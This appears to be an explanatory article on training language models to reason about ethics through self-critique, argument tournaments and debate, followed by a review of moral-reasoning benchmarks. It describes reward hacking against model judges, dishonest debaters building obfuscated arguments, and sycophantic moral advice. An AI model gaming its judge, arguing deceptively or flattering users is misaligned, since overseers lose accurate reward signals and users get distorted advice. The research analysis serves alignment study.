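# Training language models to reason about ethics through self-critique, self-play and debate

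## Self-critique, self-play and debate as ways of training a model

Self-critique, self-play and debate train a language model on text it produces itself. In self-critique, the model comments on its own draft and rewrites it, often following written principles. In self-play, copies of the model compete with or answer each other, and the model learns from the result. Debate is a form of self-play in which the copies argue against each other and are rewarded for convincing a judge.

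Researchers developed these methods largely to reduce the human grading that training requires, and first tried them on tasks such as declining harmful requests or solving mathematics problems. A model can also use them on moral questions, writing thousands of arguments about promises, loyalty or harm, criticising them and picking the best without a person reading any of them. Researchers do not yet know whether this practice improves the model's moral judgement or only makes its arguments more persuasive.

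### Imitation, reward and judges

A language model is first trained to predict text. It is given the start of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next one more probable. After training on a very large amount of text, the model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it the same way on a smaller collection of questions with good answers. In this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by imitation, becoming more likely to produce text like the examples.

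In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a question. Each whole answer receives a score, called the reward, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that imitation teaches a model a specific response, while this kind of training teaches it which responses are better and which to avoid. It requires a person or an automated system to recognise better answers, but nobody has to write an ideal one.

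In the classic method, people compare pairs of answers, and their choices train a reward model to give any answer a numerical score. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a language model, and many developers now use a model for some or all comparisons. The person or model whose verdict sets the reward is called the judge. A model judge receives instructions, the question and the answers, and returns a preference or a yes or no. It has no information about the right answer except what it can infer from that text.

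Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while a model's comparisons are consistent but biased. Bias is more dangerous in training because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, while a consistent preference for, say, long and confident answers pushes the policy the same way every time. The policy then learns to raise its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. Developers usually limit the damage by subtracting from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, but this doesn't correct the judge's errors.

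For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a recorded solution, called an answer key, or run a piece of code against tests. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the advantage of such checks over a learned reward model: they remove a component that the policy could game.

### Draft, critique, rewrite

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to report a close friend at work who claimed about $4,000 in expenses for business trips he never made. The friend admitted this in confidence, and he is behind on his rent. The user adds that the company is so large it will never miss the money.

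Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described the best-known form of training by self-critique in *Constitutional AI*. They worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and designed the procedure to make an assistant harmless, but it can also be used to train a model to give moral advice. The model first drafts an answer, perhaps that the user should say nothing, because the friend trusted them and the company can afford the loss. The model then follows a fixed instruction to criticise the draft using one principle, drawn at random from a written list called the "constitution". The criticism might be that the draft excuses theft because the victim is large. The model is then instructed to rewrite the answer, and the new version might advise the user to press the friend to repay the money and own up, and to go to the employer if he refuses. The cycle can repeat with a new principle,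 and Bai and colleagues ran four rounds for each prompt.

The training program then discards the critiques and fine-tunes a model on the original questions paired with the rewritten answers. By imitating these answers, the model learns to give immediately the sort of answer that previously took a round of criticism. In the reinforcement learning phase that follows, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to a question, and a judge model picks one according to a principle, for example that the better answer is the one a wise and ethical person would be more likely to give. Many such choices are used to train a reward model, whose scores serve as the reward.

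Whoever writes the principles sets the standard here. Bai and colleagues used 16 for each phase, chose them in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and recommended that a larger set of stakeholders redevelop them. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) examines how far a model's behaviour depends on the principles its developers pick. It could depend on them a good deal in the fraud case, where a principle against assisting illegal conduct favours reporting and one about kindness may favour silence. Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the company's reasons, and Claude itself uses this document to write and rank answers for training.

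Even with a good list, the model can make mistakes because it is criticising its own draft. If it accepted while drafting that the company would never miss the money, it may accept the same thing while reviewing. It can also find faults that are not there; Bai and colleagues noticed that critiques from their largest model were often inaccurate or overstated. No step in the imitation phase checks whether a rewrite improved on its draft, so the model learns from the rewrites that did and the ones that did not.

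### Eight arguments and a tournament

Another loop uses no written moral principles. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) built it at Google DeepMind specifically for moral dilemmas, taken from classic novels, and describe it in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. The policy receives a dilemma and one of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics, and writes eight arguments from that framework. On the fraud question, eight utilitarian answers might weigh the friend's hardship against the harm to the firm and to honest colleagues, and could reach different conclusions.

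The same model, with the same weights, then judges the arguments. It compares all 28 pairs of the eight arguments in both orders, making 56 comparisons. Its instructions list 15 aspects of a good argument under the headings of logic, rhetoric and dialectic (roughly, how well an argument deals with the other side). It gives a preference under each heading and one overall, but only the overall preference counts towards the reward. If reversing the order changes which argument the judge prefers, its choice depended on the presentation rather than the content. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call this a presentation flip and score it as a tie.

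A statistical model turns the wins and ties into a strength *s* for each argument. The probability that argument *i* beats argument *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}}$$

where ν is a number above 1 that leaves room for ties. With ν at 2, for instance, two equally strong arguments would each win a third of the time and tie in the remaining third. The program subtracts a penalty from arguments that are long for their group, which gives the reward *r*, and then compares each reward with the average of the other seven:

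$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If an argument gets a reward of 1.2 and the others in its group average 0.3, its advantage *A* is 0.9, and training makes the argument more probable. Arguments with a negative advantage become less probable.

The researchers outline the standard in the list of aspects, and the model fills in the rest each time it decides which of two arguments is better. Because the policy and the judge share weights, the standard also changes during training. Lambert notes that several studies have found that models prefer their own writing to that of others, and here the judge reads only the model's own writing. The scoring is also purely relative, so if all eight arguments assume that the company will never miss the money, one of them still wins the tournament and training reinforces it. Finally, the judge rates how well an argument makes its case, so a skilful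 argument for the wrong conclusion can score highly.

### Attack and defence before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models through a zero-sum debate game. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. They suggested telling the judge to choose whichever side said the most useful true thing. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

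Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, turned the idea into a working procedure for mathematics problems, with a second model in place of the human judge. Applied to the fraud question, the procedure would begin with one copy of the policy, Alice, answering that the user should report the friend this week and giving reasons. A second copy, Bob, reads the answer and attacks it, perhaps arguing that Alice never considered giving the friend a chance to repay. Both can reason in private first, but the opponent and the judge see only the finished text. The judge is a weaker model whose weights never change. It reads the question, the answer and the attack, and votes eight times on whether Alice should win. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts, so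 that model learns from both rewards. A longer version lets Alice reply before the vote. Removing Bob turns the procedure into consultancy, the usual comparison case for debate, in which one model argues to a judge without an opponent.

The judge and its instructions set the standard. In mathematics, the instruction is simply to decide whether the final answer is correct. On the fraud question, "correct" has no agreed meaning, so the judge would have to define it using its own moral leanings.

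Bob is an obvious source of error because he is rewarded whenever the judge turns against Alice, even when her answer is sound. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but such a prompt doesn't change the reward. They also limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words so that Bob couldn't win by length, and acknowledged that such a limit can keep a critic from making a subtle point. This matters in ethics, where objections are often subtle. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that once the debaters become more capable than the judge, training may reinforce sophisticated errors that the judge finds plausible and cannot refute.

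### Verdict, reasons, behaviour and persuasiveness

A model trained with one of these loops may improve in some respects and not in others. Its verdict, such as that the user should report the friend, is distinct from the reasons it gives for that verdict. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides skill with reasons into several parts, including identifying the morally relevant features of a case, giving each its proper weight, and recognising when information is missing. A good adviser would want to know, for example, whether the firm already suspects somebody else.

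A right verdict can rest on a bad reason. Many people would accept the advice in "Report him, because his job may then fall to you", but few would accept the reason. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. They worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

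Behaviour is what the model does when it acts itself. Companies now give models access to email and accounts, and a model that processes expense claims might come across the friend's false receipts. Even if it can write an excellent essay on the user's dilemma, it might approve the claim because its instructions reward speed. Anthropic tests for such gaps with staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Applied to the user's question, all three loops train what a model writes about somebody else's choice, so they don't train behaviour directly.

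Persuasiveness is how often an argument convinces a judge of its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right. The tournament and the debate both reward persuasiveness, since an argument scores by convincing the judge. An argument can do this with better reasons, but also with a confident tone or by agreeing with what the judge already believes.

### What an answer key makes visible

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because an answer key lets an observer see when reward and correctness diverge. They kept the key out of debate training and used it only for measurement. They tracked the reward, the share of Alice's final answers that were right, and how well the judge's decisions matched the key. They measured reward hacking by checking whether the reward rose while the judge's agreement with the key fell, which would mean the policy had learned to exploit the judge. Developers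 could also use a key to decide when to stop, before further training does harm.

Most moral questions have no answer key, so the reward is the only measure of progress. Suppose a judge's approval of the policy's answers to workplace dilemmas rises from 50% to 80% over a month of training. The policy may have learned to identify what matters in these dilemmas, or it may have learned which phrases win the judge's approval, and the approval rate would look the same either way. Some moral questions do have answers that almost everyone accepts, such as whether to help a friend forge a receipt. These can serve as a partial answer key, but they are also the questions on which practice in argument helps least.

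Formal methods can check part of the problem. Before training, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a program translate each dilemma into logical statements and ran a solver on them. For the fraud case, the statements would describe the situation, a duty to keep the friend's confidence and a duty to tell the employer. The solver confirms that the user can fulfil either duty but not both, which rules out an easy compromise that the policy could exploit. The solver cannot show which duty outweighs the other, because the translation treats each as absolute. The judge decides that without any formal check.

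## Theory: why arguing might improve moral judgment, and why it might not

The theoretical case for debate rests on the possibility that a judge who cannot work out an answer alone can still follow a dispute about it. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. A judge who stopped listening here would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can think of nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

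### Why honesty might win

A complete case for Bali would cover every point for and against every destination. The judge hears only one line of argument, but that can be enough because the debaters choose which one. If there were a stronger objection to Bali, Alice, who is arguing against it, would have raised it if she were skilled. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater has a reason to let the other's false statements pass. They also don't have to defend falsehoods, since they pick their own answers and may pick the same one. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

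Irving and colleagues also analysed an idealised version of debate in which the judge is a fast but limited program and the debaters have unlimited computing power. In one example, Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a number too large for the judge to count them, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A judge working alone can settle problems in the complexity class P, while checking one side's proof extends this to NP, and judging a long enough debate extends it to PSPACE, which includes perfect play in turn-limited Go.

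Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels. They could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance. The honest player won 88.9% of the time.

### Where a moral debate comes to rest

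Each of these debates ends at something the judge can check, such as a pixel or a single number. Some disputes about the expenses fraud would too. If Alice says that the firm has no confidential way to report a colleague, Bob can quote the staff handbook. Others would end at a claim such as "a promise of secrecy does not cover theft", which the judge can assess only by moral conviction. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists as an open question whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are not easy to fact-check.

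Irving and colleagues raised the same doubt. They thought someone could easily accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, and they asked whether argument could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong from the start. Their main worry was belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may need to refute it with premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and teaching people to judge better. They also proposed an experiment that would take questions on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and measure whether extra steps of debate reduce it. This experiment can only test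 for biases that the experimenters already recognise, so it would miss moral errors they share with the judges.

Moral verdicts also tend to depend on several considerations at once, while a debate follows only one. One debater could summarise how the considerations balance, and the other could attack any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues expect this to work when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure about other cases. The fraud question may be one of those other cases. The user's promise might matter less because the friend extracted it to hide a theft, so nobody can decide how much the promise matters without first discussing the theft.

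### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can fail even on questions with a definite answer. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) describes tests in which people debated physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. The idealised theory excluded this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power.

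In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, the honest debater knows that one of the opponent's claims is false but can't say which. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two huge primes has factors, but finding them could take longer than any debater has. A dishonest debater can then claim that the number has no factor below some value and none above it. Barnes and Christiano also give a method for making such arguments about almost anything. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that it holds and supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support a false conclusion.

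If an argument has 200 steps and one of them is false, a judge who checks ten at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. Honest arguments can be just as long, so the judge can't solve this by distrusting all long arguments. An expert may know an answer through experience and concepts that a layperson lacks, and may need many steps to justify it without them. Moral understanding may often be like this. An experienced mediator might see at once that the friend would repay the money if given a week, but have great trouble proving it.

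*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to Bob's error. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

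Suppose that one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low in this way with computation comparable to hers, as long as each claim is split into only a few subclaims.

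An honest prover has to meet two conditions to be sure of winning. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then an argument is ρ-stable when

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, so a 5% doubt about each can leave a 50% doubt about the conclusion. Under the theorem, an honest prover's expected reward is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where *d* is the depth of the splitting. At depth 2, this bound is 1/64 for the drug and 1/1000 for the ten-step argument. The smaller the bound, the more computation Bob needs to keep a dishonest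 prover's reward below it. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and have since joined the paper.

The protocol rejects correct arguments if they are too unstable. In ethics, this would favour a case built from many separate considerations over a long derivation from first principles, even if the derivation is sound. The proof also uses human judgment as the ground truth, so at best the protocol extends the judge's standards to questions too large for the judge to handle unaided. If the judge thinks that theft from a large company hardly matters, even a perfect debate will produce answers that reflect that opinion.

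### What "correct" could mean

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines debate error as the distance between a debate's outcome and the question's true answer. This definition is clear for moral questions only if they have true answers, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

A moral realist thinks that whether the user should report the friend does not depend on what anybody believes about it, so debate error exists even though nobody has an answer key to measure it with. Debate would reduce the error if judges are more reliable about small moral questions than about large ones. Some realists would expect this, such as intuitionists, who hold that people grasp basic moral truths directly, by something like perception. A judge's response to a simple case might then serve as the pixel. But a realist also has to explain how whole societies have misperceived moral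 truths. For most of history slavery was an ordinary part of life, and judges who accepted it would have brought that acceptance to every small question as well. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is also difficult to apply here, because a liar knows the truth and hides it. Two copies of a model may instead share the same moral mistake, in which case neither has a lie to expose.

An anti-realist denies that there are moral facts of this kind. Many anti-realists draw on David Hume. *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) summarises his view that reason can show that an action will kill many innocent people, but cannot advise against the action unless we care about them. A "correct" verdict might then be the one a judge would reach if they had the facts right and didn't contradict themselves. Debate could do a good deal to help a judge reach that verdict. For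 example, Bob could show that the company did miss the money and blamed a junior clerk, or that the user would have reported a stranger for the same thing. But if two judges agree on all such points and one still cares more about loyalty, then on this view there is nothing left for a debate to discover, and the choice of judge determines which values decide the verdict.

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed a method that people on either side of this dispute can use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as adjusting principles and judgments to each other in the light of argument and theory. It starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are informed, calm and have nothing to gain or lose. The user might begin with the principle that one keeps every confidence. Bob then describes a friend who confides that he is about to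 drive home drunk. The user would obviously speak up, and so narrows the principle to confidences that conceal no continuing harm. The user then has to ask whether the false claims in the original case have stopped, since the answer may change the verdict on that case. Adjustment continues until principles and judgments agree. Even the firmest convictions can be revised along the way, so Rawls called them "provisional fixed points".

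For someone who follows Rawls, a correct moral answer is one that survives reflective equilibrium, the process of revising principles and convictions until they fit together. An opponent who searches for counterexamples and rival principles seems well suited to this process, but the rules of the 2018 debate game are less so. In the holiday debate, Alice should lose if she abandons Alaska and proposes Hawaii instead, because changing her answer concedes that the first one was wrong. Reflective equilibrium requires such changes. It also requires the person judging to revise convictions, and a judge model with fixed weights starts every debate with the same ones.

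Training against such a judge may therefore produce only what philosophers call a narrow equilibrium, in which principles put someone's existing judgments in order. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares this to a grammar that describes how a person speaks. Reaching a wide equilibrium also involves weighing rival moral theories and the arguments for them, which can overturn the initial judgments. Even then, people with different convictions may reach different conclusions, and the method does not rule out starting from a confident mistake.

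The philosopher Norman Daniels added a safeguard against circularity. A background theory adds support to a principle only if the theory doesn't rest on the same judgments as the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the independence constraint. It is hard to meet when one model supplies the judgments, the principles and the theories, and then assesses how well they fit.

### How people argue about right and wrong

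Research on human argument provides some evidence about whether judges respond to good reasons. Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate other people's arguments. This would explain why people look for support for what they already think, since they need it to convince others. It also predicts that people will reason better in a group whose members disagree. One test of this is the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% of people solve it alone, while groups reached 80%. In transcripts, most participants gave up a wrong answer only after somebody had thoroughly convinced them.

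The card task has a demonstrable solution. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their later book, the same two psychologists acknowledge that moral questions offer no clear benchmark and use children's disagreements as a substitute. In one experiment, nine-year-olds heard about John, who broke six cups by accident, and David, who broke one while trying to take sweets. Most thought John was naughtier. When children who disagreed discussed the stories in pairs, they were five times more likely to end up thinking David was naughtier. Arguing moved them towards the better answer, but adults already agreed on that answer.

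Haidt, also a psychologist, thinks reasoning plays a smaller part in moral judgment. He and his colleagues told people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and who suffer no harm. Most said it was wrong and then searched for reasons. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, which the story rules out, and many ended by saying that they just knew it was wrong. Haidt concluded that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then reason like a lawyer building a case. He thinks that when an argument does change somebody's mind, it usually does so more by triggering a new intuition than by its logic. He presents this as a description of how people judge, which leaves open how they should.

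Haidt's theory and Mercier and Sperber's both treat reasoning as something people do mostly for an audience, and Mercier (2011) recounts in *The Argumentative Theory* that Haidt has praised his and Sperber's paper. The theories differ on how listeners judge arguments. According to Mercier, people are strongly biased when they produce arguments but better at evaluating those of others, so good reasons tend to win where there is enough disagreement. If Haidt is right, a judge may be responding to whichever argument stirred the stronger feeling.

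History has examples of both. Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal, used his great skill in argument to find reasons against freeing slaves. British abolitionists showed the public that the slave trade contradicted its ideals, and gathered masses of evidence about the trade. In 1792 three quarters of the House of Commons voted for gradual abolition, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* treats this as a victory for argument. But the campaign also relied on poems and the memoirs of freed slaves, which could have worked in the way Haidt describes, and economic and international politics helped too. Jefferson's case is more relevant to training, because it shows that someone who gets better at arguing can also get better at finding excuses.

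Neither theory gives much reason to expect large gains from self-critique, which resembles a person reasoning alone. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, is more hopeful about solitary thought. He accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but holds that it now also supports reflection and decisions with serious consequences. The tournament described earlier looks more like a group of people who already agree, because one model writes all eight arguments from one ethical framework. Mercier and Sperber report that discussion in such groups tends to harden the shared opinion. Debate training supplies an opponent, but Bob cannot concede and share the credit. These analogies come from human psychology and may not hold for language models.

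### The best of eight arguments

As an illustration, suppose a judge responds to both good reasons and persuasive style, so that the judge's score *S* for an argument is the sum of its quality *Q* and its rhetoric *R*. Suppose also that *Q* and *R* vary independently across arguments and are normally distributed with mean zero. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and rhetoric a standard deviation of 2, so rhetoric accounts for more of the variation in scores. The variance of the score is 1 + 4 = 5, and its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24.

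A model writes eight arguments, and training copies the one with the highest score. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of about 2.24, the winner scores about 3.18 above the mean. Quality contributes a fifth of the variance, so a fifth of this gain, about 0.64, comes from better quality. The other four fifths, about 2.55, comes from more persuasive rhetoric.

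The result changes if quality and rhetoric are correlated. With a correlation of *r*, the expected gain in quality is

$$1.42 \times \frac{1 + 2r}{\sqrt{5 + 4r}}$$

This is negative whenever *r* is below −0.5.

| Correlation between quality and rhetoric | Change in quality | Change in rhetoric | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.08 | +2.69 | +3.77 |
| 0 | +0.64 | +2.55 | +3.18 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +2.47 | +2.47 |
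| −0.7 | −0.38 | +2.50 | +2.11 |

The score rises in every row, even the last, where quality falls. A negative correlation between score and quality is plausible in ethics because a careful answer may admit doubt, concede points to the other side, or reach a conclusion the judge dislikes.

An opponent could help by making the judge less sensitive to style. If Bob's objections halved the standard deviation of rhetoric to 1, the gain in quality when quality and rhetoric are uncorrelated would rise from 0.64 to about 1.01. Quality could also no longer fall, because it falls only when the correlation is below minus the ratio of quality's standard deviation to rhetoric's. That threshold would now be −1, and no correlation can be lower. If Bob won through his own rhetoric, he would have the opposite effect, and the theory cannot predict which kind of Bob training will produce.

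## Tests of moral reasoning and what they measure

Only experiments can show whether training a model on moral arguments improves the quality of its arguments or just their rhetoric, and they need a measure independent of the judge that set the reward. Researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. Some moral benchmarks compare a model's verdict with a recorded answer. Others rephrase a question to see whether the verdict changes, or check whether the model agrees with whoever is asking. The most detailed one scores the reasons a model gives, regardless of its verdict.

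### Matching a recorded answer

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, the best-known early benchmark. It contains more than 130,000 short examples covering justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In one of the virtue ethics examples, Eric sees a man running towards a lift and presses the button that closes the doors. The model has to identify Eric's behaviour as rude rather than, say, polite or shy.

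The team wanted uncontroversial examples, so they discarded those on which annotators disagreed. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict what most people would say about an easy case. That was an achievement in 2020, since the best models still got many examples wrong. But a high score reveals little about how a model handles hard cases, such as whether to report a friend's expenses fraud, because the team would have discarded them.

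Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) asked in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* whether the benchmark is valid. Drawing on moral theory and psychology, they argued that a sound test needs a clear account of what ethics is and how it relates to people's opinions. In the utilitarian examples, for example, the model ranks two situations by how pleasant they are for the person in them. Utilitarians care about pleasure, but their theory concerns which action produces the most well-being for everyone, and a model can rank the situations without considering any action or anyone else.

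Fables are another source of recorded answers, because they traditionally come with a moral. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) used them to build MORABLES, a multiple-choice benchmark. For example, a fox who cannot reach some grapes declares them sour, and the model has to infer that people belittle what they cannot have. The wrong options fit the story only on the surface. This takes more abstraction than labelling Eric rude. A fable and its moral may have appeared together in a model's training data, so Marcuzzo and colleagues also wrote altered versions to expose memorised answers. Even the best models rejected their own earlier answer in roughly 20% of cases when the framing of the choice changed. MORABLES measures whether a model can find the lesson a story teaches, not whether the lesson is good advice.

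### Changing what should not matter

A consistency test can be scored without an answer key. MoralChoice (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives a model a sentence of context and two possible actions. In 687 scenarios one action is clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. Another 680 are dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide, in which both actions break a moral rule. The researchers put each question to the model in three formats, with the options in both orders, and recorded whether its answer stayed the same. A verdict that changes with the order of the options is a presentation flip, like those in the tournament of arguments.

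Later studies varied the wording more freely. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reviews evidence that models match human preferences in clear cases but change their judgments between paraphrases with the same meaning. Models can also miss a change in meaning when the wording stays almost the same. A 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's ratings at 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a follow-up that changed a few words in some of these scenarios to alter their meaning, which opened notable gaps between the models' ratings and people's. A similar edit to the fraud case might replace "trips he never made" with "trips he never enjoyed", which turns a theft into a legitimate claim.

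Consistency tests detect only the first of these failures. A model that always gave the same verdict on expenses, whatever the friend had done, would pass them. Good judgment requires consistency, but training could also make a model more consistent by making it rigid.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used MoralChoice to test whether irrelevant emotional text affects a model's choices. They put a short story in front of each scenario, joined to it by the word "Later". A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out stories about events such as a death in the family, which might excuse somebody from an ordinary duty. For scenarios in which one action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it, they calculated

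$$M = \frac{p_{\text{follow}}}{p_{\text{follow}} + p_{\text{break}}}$$

where each *p* is the probability that the model assigns to choosing that action.

In the clear-cut scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered *M* by more than 30 percentage points on average for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Much of that drop came from including any story at all, since pleasant and neutral stories also lowered *M* for this model. Comparing unpleasant stories with neutral ones shows the effect of emotional tone more clearly, and the largest average drop for any model in that comparison was a little over 10 points. On a set of everyday actions, unpleasant text made Qwen3-4B, another small model, over 15 points more likely to answer "It's wrong" than neutral text did.

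Shaw and colleagues tested four models, three of which have only 3 or 4 billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no significant shift on the everyday actions or on a set of personal disputes from Reddit. On MoralChoice, the models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The results are therefore best read as evidence about the quick judgments of small models. The method would still suit a comparison before and after training, because a model whose moral reasoning has improved should be less influenced by an irrelevant bad smell.

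### Siding with the user

Many people who ask for moral advice want to hear that they are right. Cheng and colleagues (2025) built ELEPHANT to measure how far models go along with this. One part measures framing acceptance, in which a model accepts the assumptions in a question without examining them. A user who asks how to deal with a difficult coworker has already decided that the coworker is the difficult one, and a good adviser might ask what happened. In the fraud case, the assumption would be that such a large company will never miss the money.

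Another part tests for moral sycophancy, or siding with whoever tells the story. Cheng and colleagues took personal conflicts from Reddit and presented each from both sides. In the fraud example, one prompt would come from the user, who is thinking of reporting a friend, and the other from the friend, who feels betrayed by the threat. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong. Across 11 models, responses also protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human responses did.

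The two-sided test can expose a bad verdict even when people disagree about the right one. But a retelling may leave out or add facts that justify a different answer. The test also can't show that a model has picked the right side just because it sticks to it.

### Scoring the reasons

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed *MoReBench* to score the reasoning in an answer, so answers with opposite verdicts can both do well. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios. In about 59% of them the model advises a person, and in the rest it acts as an AI system that has to decide for itself. In one scenario, a Himalayan expedition hopes to collect medical data near a summit. Alex, the most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness, and a colleague, Maya, insists that she can monitor him. The weather is about to turn, and the leader has minutes to decide whether to push on.

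The team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates, to write a rubric for each scenario. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that describe what a good answer should contain or avoid. Each rubric has 20 to 49 criteria, for a total of 23,018. The team told the experts to favour no moral theory and to include only points that most good answers would share. A second expert then reviewed each rubric.

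The expert gives each criterion a nonzero weight from −3 to +3. A weight of +3 means an answer without the point is fundamentally flawed, +2 marks a key feature of a strong answer, and +1 marks a detail that is nice to have. Negative weights range from −1 for a minor flaw to −3 for an error that makes the answer harmful or invalidates its reasoning. Fewer than one criterion in ten is negative. Each criterion also belongs to one of five dimensions.

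| Dimension | What a good answer does | Share of criteria | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Notices the relevant considerations and states its assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Reasons systematically and supports its claims | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Logical process | Explains how the considerations bear on each other | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Clarifies the options and what would follow from them | 16.1% | 50.1% |
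| Harmless outcome | Avoids illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

The last column gives the average for 14 models from 2025. Chiu and colleagues mainly scored the models' thinking traces, the text a model writes before its final answer. They scored summaries of the traces for models such as GPT-5, whose developers keep the full trace private.

A judge model, GPT-oss-120b, reads the trace and answers yes or no to each criterion. To check the judge, two expert philosophers graded three models' answers to 100 scenarios, and one philosopher's verdicts on the 7,176 pairs of answer and criterion served as the reference. The researchers measured agreement by macro-F1, which weights yes and no verdicts equally and is 100 for a perfect match. The judge scored 77.2 and the other philosopher 74.9, so GPT-oss-120b is about as reliable as a second philosopher at deciding whether an answer makes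 a particular point. That task is much narrower than deciding whether an argument is sound.

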